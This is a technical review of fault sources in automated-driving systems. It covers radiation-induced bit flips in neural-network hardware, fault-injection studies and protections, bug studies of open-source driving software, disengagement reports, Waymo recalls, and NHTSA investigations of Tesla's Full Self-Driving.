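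Fault injection is cheaper than beam time and lets researchers follow an error from its origin. Its weakness is that researchers have to decide what a fault looks like. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with single bit flips and with a mixture of faults that included errors across whole groups of 32 calculations. The share of faults that were critical was 3.5 times as high with the mixture for 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times as high for 32-bit numbers. The mixture also came close to the beam results, though the test may somewhat overstate the agreement because the researchers injected faults only on images for which the beam had already produced critical errors. Still, the gap between single flips and the mixture is large enough to suggest that studies using single flips underestimate the danger on a GPU.

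### Which bits and layers matter

Single-flip studies are still useful for finding a network's weak points. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, found that the effect of a flip depends on the number format, the values, the type of layer and how the hardware reuses data. Because a network reuses the same weight at many positions in an image, one flipped weight can damage thousands of intermediate results.

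Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues examined a network that assigns each pixel of a road scene to a class such as road, lane markings, vegetation or sky. They injected 155,000 single-bit flips into its parameters and measured what share of pixels changed class in ten test images. Flips in the top exponent bit did by far the most damage, as expected from the arithmetic above.

They could also predict the size of the error in the network's last layer. This layer adds a fixed number, called a bias, to each of six class scores and picks the class with the highest score for each pixel. All six biases are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so flipping the top exponent bit of one makes it enormous. If that bias is positive, the network picks its class for every pixel. For a class that should cover 45 per cent of the pixels, the other 55 per cent are then wrong. If the bias is negative, the network never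 picks the class, and only the pixels that belong to it are wrong. The average predicted error over the six biases is 37 per cent of pixels, close to the 34 per cent they measured.

The most sensitive parameters were the factors that rescale the numbers after each layer. In this network they lie between 0.1 and 2, so a flip in the top exponent bit produces a huge number, infinity or NaN, which usually ruins the whole output. Weights were less sensitive because many of them multiply an input of zero, so the product stays zero even if a flip raises the weight to 10<sup>38</sup>.

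Removing 99 per cent of the network's parameters barely reduced its accuracy but made each flip more harmful, because fewer of the remaining parameters were redundant. The smaller network may still be safer than the original, because its memory shrinks from 119 to 1.2 megabytes and radiation hits it about a hundredth as often. If each flip is ten times as likely to do harm, the smaller network fails about a tenth as often.

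Using 8-bit integers avoids the enormous numbers, but the hardware has to add up thousands of products of 8-bit numbers in a larger register, where a flip can do more harm. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, injected flips into a simulated 8-bit accelerator, a chip specialised for running neural networks. Flips in its 8-bit registers hardly ever changed a classification. In a simple network reading handwritten digits, up to 25 per cent of flips in the 32-bit registers that hold the running totals changed the classification.

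The damage is large because most of the upper bits in these registers are normally unused. A flip in one of them can add a billion to a total of a few thousand. The next circuit limits the total to the 8-bit range, so the result is at most 127, which may still be far from the correct value. Running totals also stay in their registers longer than other intermediate results, so they are exposed to radiation for longer.

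In a more redundant network for the same digits, the worst share fell from 25 to about 2.5 per cent. It rose to 30 per cent when Jonckers and colleagues used a similar network on harder images, which the network classified correctly only 71 per cent of the time. They attribute the rise to the network's smaller margin for error on these images. If they are right, a flip that is harmless when a pedestrian is clearly visible could change the network's output when the pedestrian is barely visible in the dark.

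Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, compared older image networks with transformers, a newer design in which every part of an image can influence every other part. Accuracy began to fall at about three flips per ten billion bits processed in ResNet18, one of the older networks, and at about nine in two transformers. One reason is that a transformer's attention step converts its scores into numbers between 0 and 1, which limits the size of an error. These error rates are far above natural ones, since by rough calculation three flips per ten billion bits would mean several flips for every image processed by a network of ResNet18's size. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often either design would fail on the road.

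Tyagi and colleagues used the detailed circuit design of Arm's Ethos-U55, a commercial accelerator that chip makers have used in driver-monitoring systems. They injected more than two million faults for each of three networks. They estimated that all four versions of the accelerator met the standard for levels B and C but missed the one for level D. The estimate depends on how much of a chip's 10 FIT they allot to the accelerator, which they base on its share of the chip's area. Their ranking of the circuits depends less on that choice. The units that direct data and decode weights caused silent errors more readily than most others, although they are small.

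Researchers disagree about whether newer chips are more vulnerable. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues write that smaller circuits and lower voltages make the problem worse. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that silent errors in the Ethos-U55 would be 3.3 times less frequent with 7-nanometre circuits than with 16-nanometre ones, because each circuit collects less charge from a passing particle. Both can be right, because a newer chip may have a lower error rate per bit but hold so many more bits that its total error rate rises.

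### Flips in a complete driving system

A changed detection does not necessarily cause a crash. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that traces the effects of faults through to the car's behaviour in the CARLA simulator. The tool can damage sensor data, flip bits, add noise to a network's weights or delay its commands, and it counts accidents and traffic violations per kilometre. The published results cover damaged sensor data and delays, but not bit flips. The delay results are relevant because a computer that freezes after a flip also delays its commands. One of the tested delays was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Such delays significantly increased traffic violations.

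Much the same team then tested two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019). They first flipped random bits in the results of GPU instructions during 2,400 simulated highway drives with DriveAV. They left out memory because they assumed ECC protects it. The software crashed or froze in 7.35 per cent of the runs, and the throttle, brake or steering commands changed in 1.9 per cent. None of the runs ended in a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or drifting more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane.

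Jha and colleagues give several reasons why most flips did no harm. A driving system calculates new commands many times a second, so a correct command soon replaces a wrong one. If a flip opens the throttle for a hundredth of a second and the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car gains only about 0.1 km/h before the next command arrives. The software also combines several sensors, tracks objects over time and smooths its commands, which all reduce the effect of a single wrong value. On an open road, the car may have enough room to recover even from a serious mistake.

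A run of 2,400 drives without a hazard is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with up to about one harmful flip in 800. If flips occurred in the unprotected circuits at a rate of 20,000 FIT, one in 800 would mean 25 dangerous failures per billion hours, two and a half times the limit for level D.

Random injection is a slow way to find dangerous bit flips. For each Apollo scenario, Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 possible faults by combining 2,400 moments with 41 ways of corrupting an output, such as setting the brake to zero or deleting an obstacle. Simulating them all at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days.

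Their alternative is to predict which faults are worth simulating. They measure safety at each moment by

δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>,

where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is above zero. They record a drive without faults, then use a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable influences the others, to estimate what would follow if one variable had a different value. From the predicted speed and position they calculate a new δ. If δ was positive before the fault and is zero or negative after it, they put the fault on the list for simulation.

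In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane, cutting the margin δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and δ falls below zero. The same fault a few seconds earlier would have reduced the 20-metre margin only slightly.

The method found 561 critical faults in less than four hours, whereas several weeks of random injection had found none. When the researchers simulated the 561 faults, which took about 54 more hours, 460 of them produced hazards. They occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 moments examined, mostly when the car first registered a pedestrian, began to brake, or rounded a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. Across the three scenarios, about one fault in 640 led to a hazard, so it is not surprising that random tests missed them.

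The comparison with random injection is indirect because the GPU flips were in NVIDIA's system, while the 561 faults are extreme values forced on the outputs of Apollo's programs. Jha and colleagues do not establish how often a real flip would produce such a value. Their simulated systems also received new sensor data only 7.5 times a second, although they say that production systems run at 60 to 100 cycles a second. A wrong command may therefore have lasted about ten times as long as it would in a real car. The 561 faults show when a driving system is most vulnerable, but not how often it would fail.

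Longer faults are more dangerous. When Jha and colleagues held Apollo's throttle at its maximum for 30 frames shortly before the car needed to stop, the car could not brake in time. A flipped bit in a network weight can last at least that long if the computer doesn't reload its memory. DriveAV coped better than Apollo when an obstacle disappeared from its list, because a separate network detected free road without using the list.

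Both systems were modular designs from around 2018. The results may not apply to end-to-end networks, which may lack the separate tracking and smoothing steps that absorbed many of the errors.

### Protection and its cost

ECC commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, or 12.5 per cent more memory. The extra memory is well worth using for stored weights, where a flip would otherwise persist. Reloading the weights from a protected copy also limits how long a flip can last. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* estimates that a robot's collision-checking chip could reload its data after every 3,600 checks using at most 1 per cent more power.

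Some methods need no extra memory. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe one that replaces some of the fraction bits in each weight with check bits. The last fraction bits change a weight of 0.5 by less than a millionth, so replacing them barely affects the network.

Neither ECC nor reloading catches mistakes in the calculation itself. The most thorough remedy is to run everything on two identical circuits and compare the results. This doubles the chip area, and the computer has to repeat the calculation when the results differ, because the comparison doesn't show which circuit is wrong. With three circuits, it could accept the majority result. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that the Ethos-U55 accelerator would reach level D with 38 per cent more area if only two of its most sensitive units were duplicated and two others used sturdier flip-flops.

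Software can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose columns add up to 62 and 72. The computer can get the same totals by adding up the columns of the first matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that row by the second matrix. If a bit flip turns 43 into 59, the first column of the result adds up to 78 instead of 62. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes roughly 0.3 per cent as much work as the multiplication. It also detects the damaged blocks that ECC misses, although with floating-point numbers it must allow for rounding.

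Xue and colleagues combined a version of this check with limits on the results of other operations in a transformer. They report that the combination restored almost all of the accuracy even when flips had reduced it by 50 per cent.

Range limits work because the most harmful flips produce extremely large numbers. Engineers record the highest and lowest values that each layer produces in normal operation, and the computer replaces any value outside this range with the nearest limit. In the last layer of the road-scene network, normal values lie between about −6.8 and 11.8, so a value of 10<sup>38</sup> would become 11.8. The method adds little overhead, but it cannot catch a wrong value within the normal range. NaN needs a separate test because a computer treats it as neither above nor below any limit.

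The flipped bias in that network shows how a range limit can fail. Cutting the score for a class from 10<sup>38</sup> to 11.8 hardly helps if 11.8 is still the highest score at nearly every pixel. A limit on the stored biases would work better, because all six are smaller than 1 and the computer could flag any larger value as an error.

Fault-aware training injects flips while the network is learning, so that it relies less on any one number. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues tested this on two small image networks in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025). When accuracy was allowed to fall by one percentage point, one network tolerated about 50 per cent more flips than before and the other three times as many. Neither lost accuracy when there were no flips, and the method needs no extra hardware in the car. Flips in the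 32-bit parts do the most damage, but they made training unstable, so the researchers excluded them and assumed that the hardware would protect those parts.

ECC protects stored data, checksums protect most of the arithmetic, and range limits catch some of the remaining errors with little overhead. A few control circuits probably still need to be duplicated to meet level D. Once the computer detects an error, it can usually repeat the calculation. If it loses one frame at 30 frames per second, a car moving at 24 metres per second travels less than a metre in that time. During a ten-second restart the car travels 240 metres, so a driverless car needs a second computer that can take over.

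### Evidence from aircraft, data centres and roads

A bit flip is suspected of making a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitch down suddenly on 30 October 2025 while cruising from Cancún to Newark. The crew diverted to Tampa, and Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) mentions 15 reported injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. According to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025), industry sources said about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half of the global A320-family fleet.

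The flight-control computer that failed helps to move the elevators, which raise and lower the nose. Clyde & Co reports that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could have loaded the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. In the notice for its later directive (EASA (2026)), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency attributes the problem to a "susceptibility introduced by a software update". Radiation had always been present at cruising altitude, but the update apparently left the computer less able to cope with it, so the incident had both a hardware and a software cause. Car makers also send out frequent updates, so they should repeat their fault-injection tests when they change the software.

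Even in aviation, investigators may be unable to prove that a particle caused an incident. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian solar-physics centre, says only that a bit flip was the "most likely" trigger. An aircraft at cruising altitude receives a few hundred times as many neutrons as a car at sea level, but there are far more cars. If the factor is 300, 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day receive the same total exposure as 30 million cars driving one hour a day. Large car fleets could therefore encounter upsets as rare as those seen in aircraft, although the two use different computers and protections.

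Large data centres also reveal rare faults because they run so many processors. Engineers at Google and Facebook reported in 2021 that a small number of their processors returned wrong results without any error signal. They mainly suspected defective chips, which made the same mistakes repeatedly, rather than radiation. These reports confirm that silent data corruption happens outside the laboratory, but they do not help to estimate how often particles cause it. A defective chip in a car would also need a different remedy from a radiation-induced bit flip, because restarting the chip or repeating the calculation on it would not solve the problem.

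None of these works traces a road crash to a bit flip. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a flip leaves no physical damage and a restart erases it. Replaying the recorded sensor data on a healthy computer could show that the car's computer had probably malfunctioned, but not whether the cause was radiation, a defective chip or a software fault that depends on timing. At the 10 FIT limit, a million cars would have only three or four such failures a year, which would be easy to overlook among their ordinary crashes. Manufacturers could make these cases easier to find by saving a checksum of the network's weights and a log of memory errors with every crash record. A checksum mismatch would show that the weights had changed, although a flip in a temporary result would still leave no trace.

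## Software faults in bug reports, disengagement logs and recalls

Programming mistakes leave more evidence than bit flips. Developers of open-source driving software publish their bug fixes, and California requires companies to report when their test cars drop out of automated mode. US law requires manufacturers to file a report on every safety recall, even if the repair is a software update.

### Bugs in open-source driving software

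Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are complete driving systems with public source code. Garcia and colleagues (2020) reviewed the change history of both and classified 499 bugs by hand. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they distinguished 13 root causes (such as mistakes in algorithms, data or memory), 20 symptoms (such as a wrong speed or path) and 18 affected components, including perception, planning and control. One cause can produce several symptoms. For instance, a memory error in the perception software might freeze the program or delete a single obstacle from its list.

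The survey also describes a study by Tang and colleagues of openpilot, a driver-assistance program that owners can install in ordinary cars. Of its 235 bugs, 31 per cent concerned the connection to particular car models and 26 per cent concerned planning and control. Openpilot relies heavily on a neural network, yet faults in the network, the hardware and the user interface together made up only the remaining 43 per cent. These figures probably understate the network's share of the problems, because developers tend to record a bug when they can describe and fix it. They may never record that a detector is slightly too weak in the rain.

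*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines how developers repaired Apollo and Autoware. Of 2,473 cases linking a symptom to a type of repair, 364 involved correcting the flow of data through the software. Other repairs changed how the software tracks its state, meaning what it stores about the situation from one moment to the next. These were most common for faults in stopping and parking, obstacle processing and lane positioning.

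An invented example shows how a data-flow bug can cause a crash. Perception software sends the planner a list of obstacles ten times a second. Each list includes the time of measurement, but the planner uses only the positions. In a crowded street, perception falls behind and sends nothing for 0.8 seconds, while the planner keeps calculating new paths from the old list. In that time, a cyclist riding towards the car's path at 3 metres per second covers the 2.4 metres that separated her from it, but the planner still places her at the side. A few lines of code could fix the bug by slowing the car when the list is more than 0.2 seconds old. Each program could pass its own tests, because the fault appears only when perception is late and the planner doesn't check the list's age.

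*DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that searches for bugs by automatically varying simulated traffic scenes, guided by how badly the car drives in them. The tool found 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program called Behavior Agent, and three in the CARLA simulator. The researchers replayed each failure to find its cause, checking, for example, whether the sensors had read the scene correctly. A check for collisions helped find 76 per cent of the bugs. The tool would have more difficulty finding a bug that makes the car drive badly without hitting anything or breaking a traffic rule.

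### Disengagement logs

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, because the system reports a failure or the test driver decides to take over. As *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) explains, companies that test in California must report the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and the monthly mileage of each car.

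Banerjee and colleagues (2018) analysed California disengagement reports covering more than a million test miles and attributed most of the disengagements to machine learning. This is weak evidence about learned components. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that California sets no standard categories for causes, so each group of researchers has devised its own. A manufacturer that writes "perception discrepancy" could mean that a network missed an object, a lidar window was dirty, or a message arrived late. Researchers who count this as a machine-learning failure are relying on their own interpretation of the manufacturer's two-word description. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of reports from 2017 to 2021 that found them repetitive and often too brief for readers to reconstruct what had happened.

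Disengagement rates are also hard to interpret. Over two years, Waymo and Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company at the time) had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and their competitor Zoox had about 0.6. But the reports do not record the type of road, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so Zoox may have tested on harder streets. The reports also omit failures that another part of the system compensated for and failures that nobody noticed. The rate also depends on the test driver, since a cautious one takes over more often than one who trusts the car too much.

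Waymo simulated what would have happened in disengagements if the test driver had not taken over, and reported the cases that ended in contact with another road user in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). These cases are a better measure of safety than a raw count of disengagements, although they depend on how Waymo's simulator models other road users' reactions.

### Faults in tracking and prediction

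Crash investigations and recall reports cover fewer faults than bug databases do, but they connect each fault to what a car did in traffic.

In Tempe, the Uber car's software discarded the pedestrian's history whenever it changed her label. The NTSB also found that when the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. Uber had added this delay because false alarms had caused needless hard braking. The delay took up one of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. Engineers had written both the delay and the rule that erased her history, so neither fault came from training. There was no recall, because the cars were Uber's own test vehicles. Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and later removed the delay.

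Cruise recalled 300 cars in April 2023 after one of them drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both halves of the bus. When the rear half hid the front half, the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front half, and the car braked too late. Cruise updated the software within days.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars after a crash in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side collision, and dragged her about 6 metres. The updated software keeps the car stationary after such a crash. Cruise's engineers had chosen the response to each type of collision, so the fault was at least partly in hand-written logic, whether or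 not a trained network had classified the impact.

### Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026

Waymo has filed at least eight recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, over how its driverless cars behave.

| Filed | Vehicles | Situation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup on tow at an angle | Software |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole within the roadway | Software and map |
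| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains and gates across the road | Software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final repair is ready |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a repair is ready |
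| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Software |

The number of recalled vehicles grew tenfold because the fleet grew, not because the faults became more serious. All the cars run much the same software, so a recall usually covers nearly all of them.

Cars that share software also repeat one another's mistakes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. The software mispredicted the pickup's path, and a Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. If a human driver had made the first mistake, the next driver would probably have avoided it.

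A car can also lose information about a person whose directions it has been following. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a crash in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop and that passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. As in Tempe, the software needed to keep using an earlier observation after the current view had changed.

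According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the crash with the utility pole required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates the harm a collision would do, so that the car does not swerve for a plastic bag. Testing only the map or only the score might not have revealed the danger. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

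In other cases the car had the relevant information and responded badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car slowed down but did not stop. While its engineers worked on correcting this response, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding.

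On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction-zone fault to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight, and slows the car when it may be in one.

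Waymo has not stated in any of its filings up to July 2026 whether a trained network was at fault. It left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty or marked it "NR" (not reported). The missing road edge in the map was clearly a data error. The faulty predictions could have come from a network, hand-written rules or the way the two worked together.

### How an update can create a fault

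Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an improvement to one part of a driving system can impair another. US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's software already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past the flashing lights.

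In a hypothetical example, the car moves out of the way when the software estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the car is blocking a bus. For a stopped school bus, the old method estimates 40 per cent and the new one 60 per cent. The car now moves off when it should wait, although nobody has changed the code that makes it move. The new method may still be more accurate in traffic as a whole, so engineers who test only prediction accuracy would see an improvement.

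Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September 2025, soon after the release had reached most of its cars. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions. Without remote updates, Waymo would have had to bring thousands of cars to a workshop or take them off the road.

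Companies often release an update to a few cars first, which catches common faults better than rare ones. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and a fault appears once per million miles, the whole fleet will encounter it about twice a week. If only 1 per cent of the cars have the new software, they will encounter it about once a year. Replaying stored scenes before release can help if the collection includes the rare scene and the test checks what the whole car does.

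### When the repair does not hold

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the school-bus correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations in all. In one, a car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

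Waymo's correction may have fixed the fault it found without fixing everything that could make a car pass a stopped school bus. The incident that led to NHTSA's original investigation began on a side street. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA says the car approached the right side of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. A car could do this because its software failed to recognise the stop arm, chose the wrong place to wait, or treated the car as blocking the bus. The new investigation will look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

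Waymo's freeway repair also proved insufficient, but this took more than three months to become clear. Waymo installed new software for construction zones in about two weeks, and every driverless car had it by 29 June 2026. AutoSpies reports 11 further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States.

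Some faults cannot be fixed by a software update alone. In January 2025 Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because the circuit board of the car's computer could short out as it powered up, which cut off the rear-view camera image. No learned component was at fault. A software update changed how the computer started, to protect boards that still worked, but Tesla had to replace computers whose boards had already failed. Similarly, an update can enable software to recognise a dirty lens, but adding a heater or a second sensor requires physical work on the car.

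### Why faults in trained networks are harder to find

An engineer debugging ordinary code can replay a drive, stop the program at the wrong decision and trace the values back to the error. This is how someone would find the missing time check in the cyclist example. After the repair, the engineer can explain why the same mistake will not happen again and test the few parts that depend on the changed lines.

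A trained network contains millions of weights, and usually no single one is wrong. If the network fails to recognise the extended stop arm of a school bus, the training data may contain too few stop arms, some labels may be wrong, or the network may have learned to rely on the colour of the bus. Engineers can narrow the possibilities by hiding parts of the image and seeing whether the output changes, but they usually have to retrain the network to confirm an explanation.

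Retraining a network can change its response to every scene. Suppose the old network fails in 100 of 10,000 stored scenes. The new one corrects 60 of these failures but fails in 20 scenes that the old one handled well. Total failures drop from 100 to 60, but if those 20 scenes include pedestrians at night, the update may have made the car more dangerous.

Engineers also need a lot of driving to show that the repair worked. If a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, the repaired version would have to meet about 3,000 without an error before engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. Simulation can provide those encounters quickly, but they are useful only if the simulated buses trigger the fault in the original software. A hand-written rule that holds the car still whenever the software detects an extended stop arm is easier to check, but it cannot help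 if the network fails to detect the arm.

### What recalls leave out

Recalls cover only faults that somebody noticed and a company reported, so they can't be used to measure how often faults occur. A company may also file a recall long after the fault appears. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo had already identified the problem internally. It finished updating its fleet in December 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025, almost two and a half years after the earliest cited collision.

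Waymo's many recalls do not establish that its software is worse than its competitors', because its faults are more likely to be recorded. Its cars have no driver to correct a mistake, the company monitors the whole fleet, and police and school districts also record violations. In a Level 2 car, a driver who brakes in time may never report that the system was about to run a red light.

### Tesla and traffic violations

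NHTSA has been investigating such mistakes since 7 October 2025 in PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. These figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because they come from complaints, crash reports and the media.

Many reports concern red lights. In six, a car entered a junction on red and crashed. In at least some of the incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action at that junction, but if the fix was specific to Joppa, the underlying fault may remain elsewhere. Other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes or drove straight on from a turn-only lane.

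NHTSA plans to assess whether the software detects traffic signals, displays them correctly and responds to them, which could help separate the possible causes. Perception probably failed if the screen showed green at a red light, but the fault was more likely in the driving decision if the screen showed red and the car drove on. This evidence is weaker for an end-to-end network, because the part that draws the signal on the screen may not control the car.

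NHTSA is also investigating whether drivers, who remain responsible in a Level 2 car, had enough warning and time to intervene. A driver whose car has waited properly at a red light has little reason to expect it to move. If it then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 4 metres in the first two seconds, which may take it into the junction before the driver brakes.

Tesla's robotaxis have no such driver when they run without supervision. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports, no crashes and an estimated 1,000 vehicles involved. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

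PE25012 began as a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can close such an evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. We know of no published finding or recall from PE25012 so far. A separate NHTSA investigation into how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility has reached the engineering analysis stage.

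## A defect investigation: Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility in October 2024, almost a year before PE25012. The investigation examines whether a car on sale detects that its cameras no longer show the road clearly, and whether it warns the driver in time. Tests on corrupted recordings do not answer these questions. NHTSA can demand data that only Tesla holds, but outsiders know Tesla's answers mainly through the agency's short summaries and its letters to the company.

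### From the loss of radar to an engineering analysis

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the agency's first inquiry, says that Tesla developed a degradation detection system when it made this change. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

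On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA, which gives these dates, does not explain the seven-month gap before the report or say that the crash prompted the update.

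NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. During the inquiry, Tesla was preparing to use the same technology in cars with no driver to respond to a warning. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked about Tesla's plans for an automated driving system based on FSD.

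On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and lists six more recent incidents for review. The vehicle count rose because it now includes newer model years, so the increase does not measure how far the problem has spread.

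### What NHTSA alleges

NHTSA has narrowed its allegation. In October 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could include recognising fog but not slowing down. Since March 2026 the alleged defect has been that the degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

Under the newer wording, FSD may be defective if the software fails to detect that fog is degrading its cameras, or if it detects this but warns the driver too late or too weakly. Poor camera performance in fog is not by itself a defect. Tesla could try to fix the detection or the warning with a software update, but an update could not add radar to cars built without it.

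NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 24 requests sent to Tesla on 2 July, limits the investigation to conditions the car "cannot clear". This may exclude ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. It may even exclude bright light if the camera can compensate by changing its exposure.

A crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. Without this window, the statistics would omit crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. NHTSA's earlier *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) used a 30-second window, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver took over would count under that definition but not the later one.

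### The nine crashes

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla. It learned of none from owners' complaints, and the list in its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) is empty. Owners may not realise that glare on a camera contributed to a crash, or may blame themselves.

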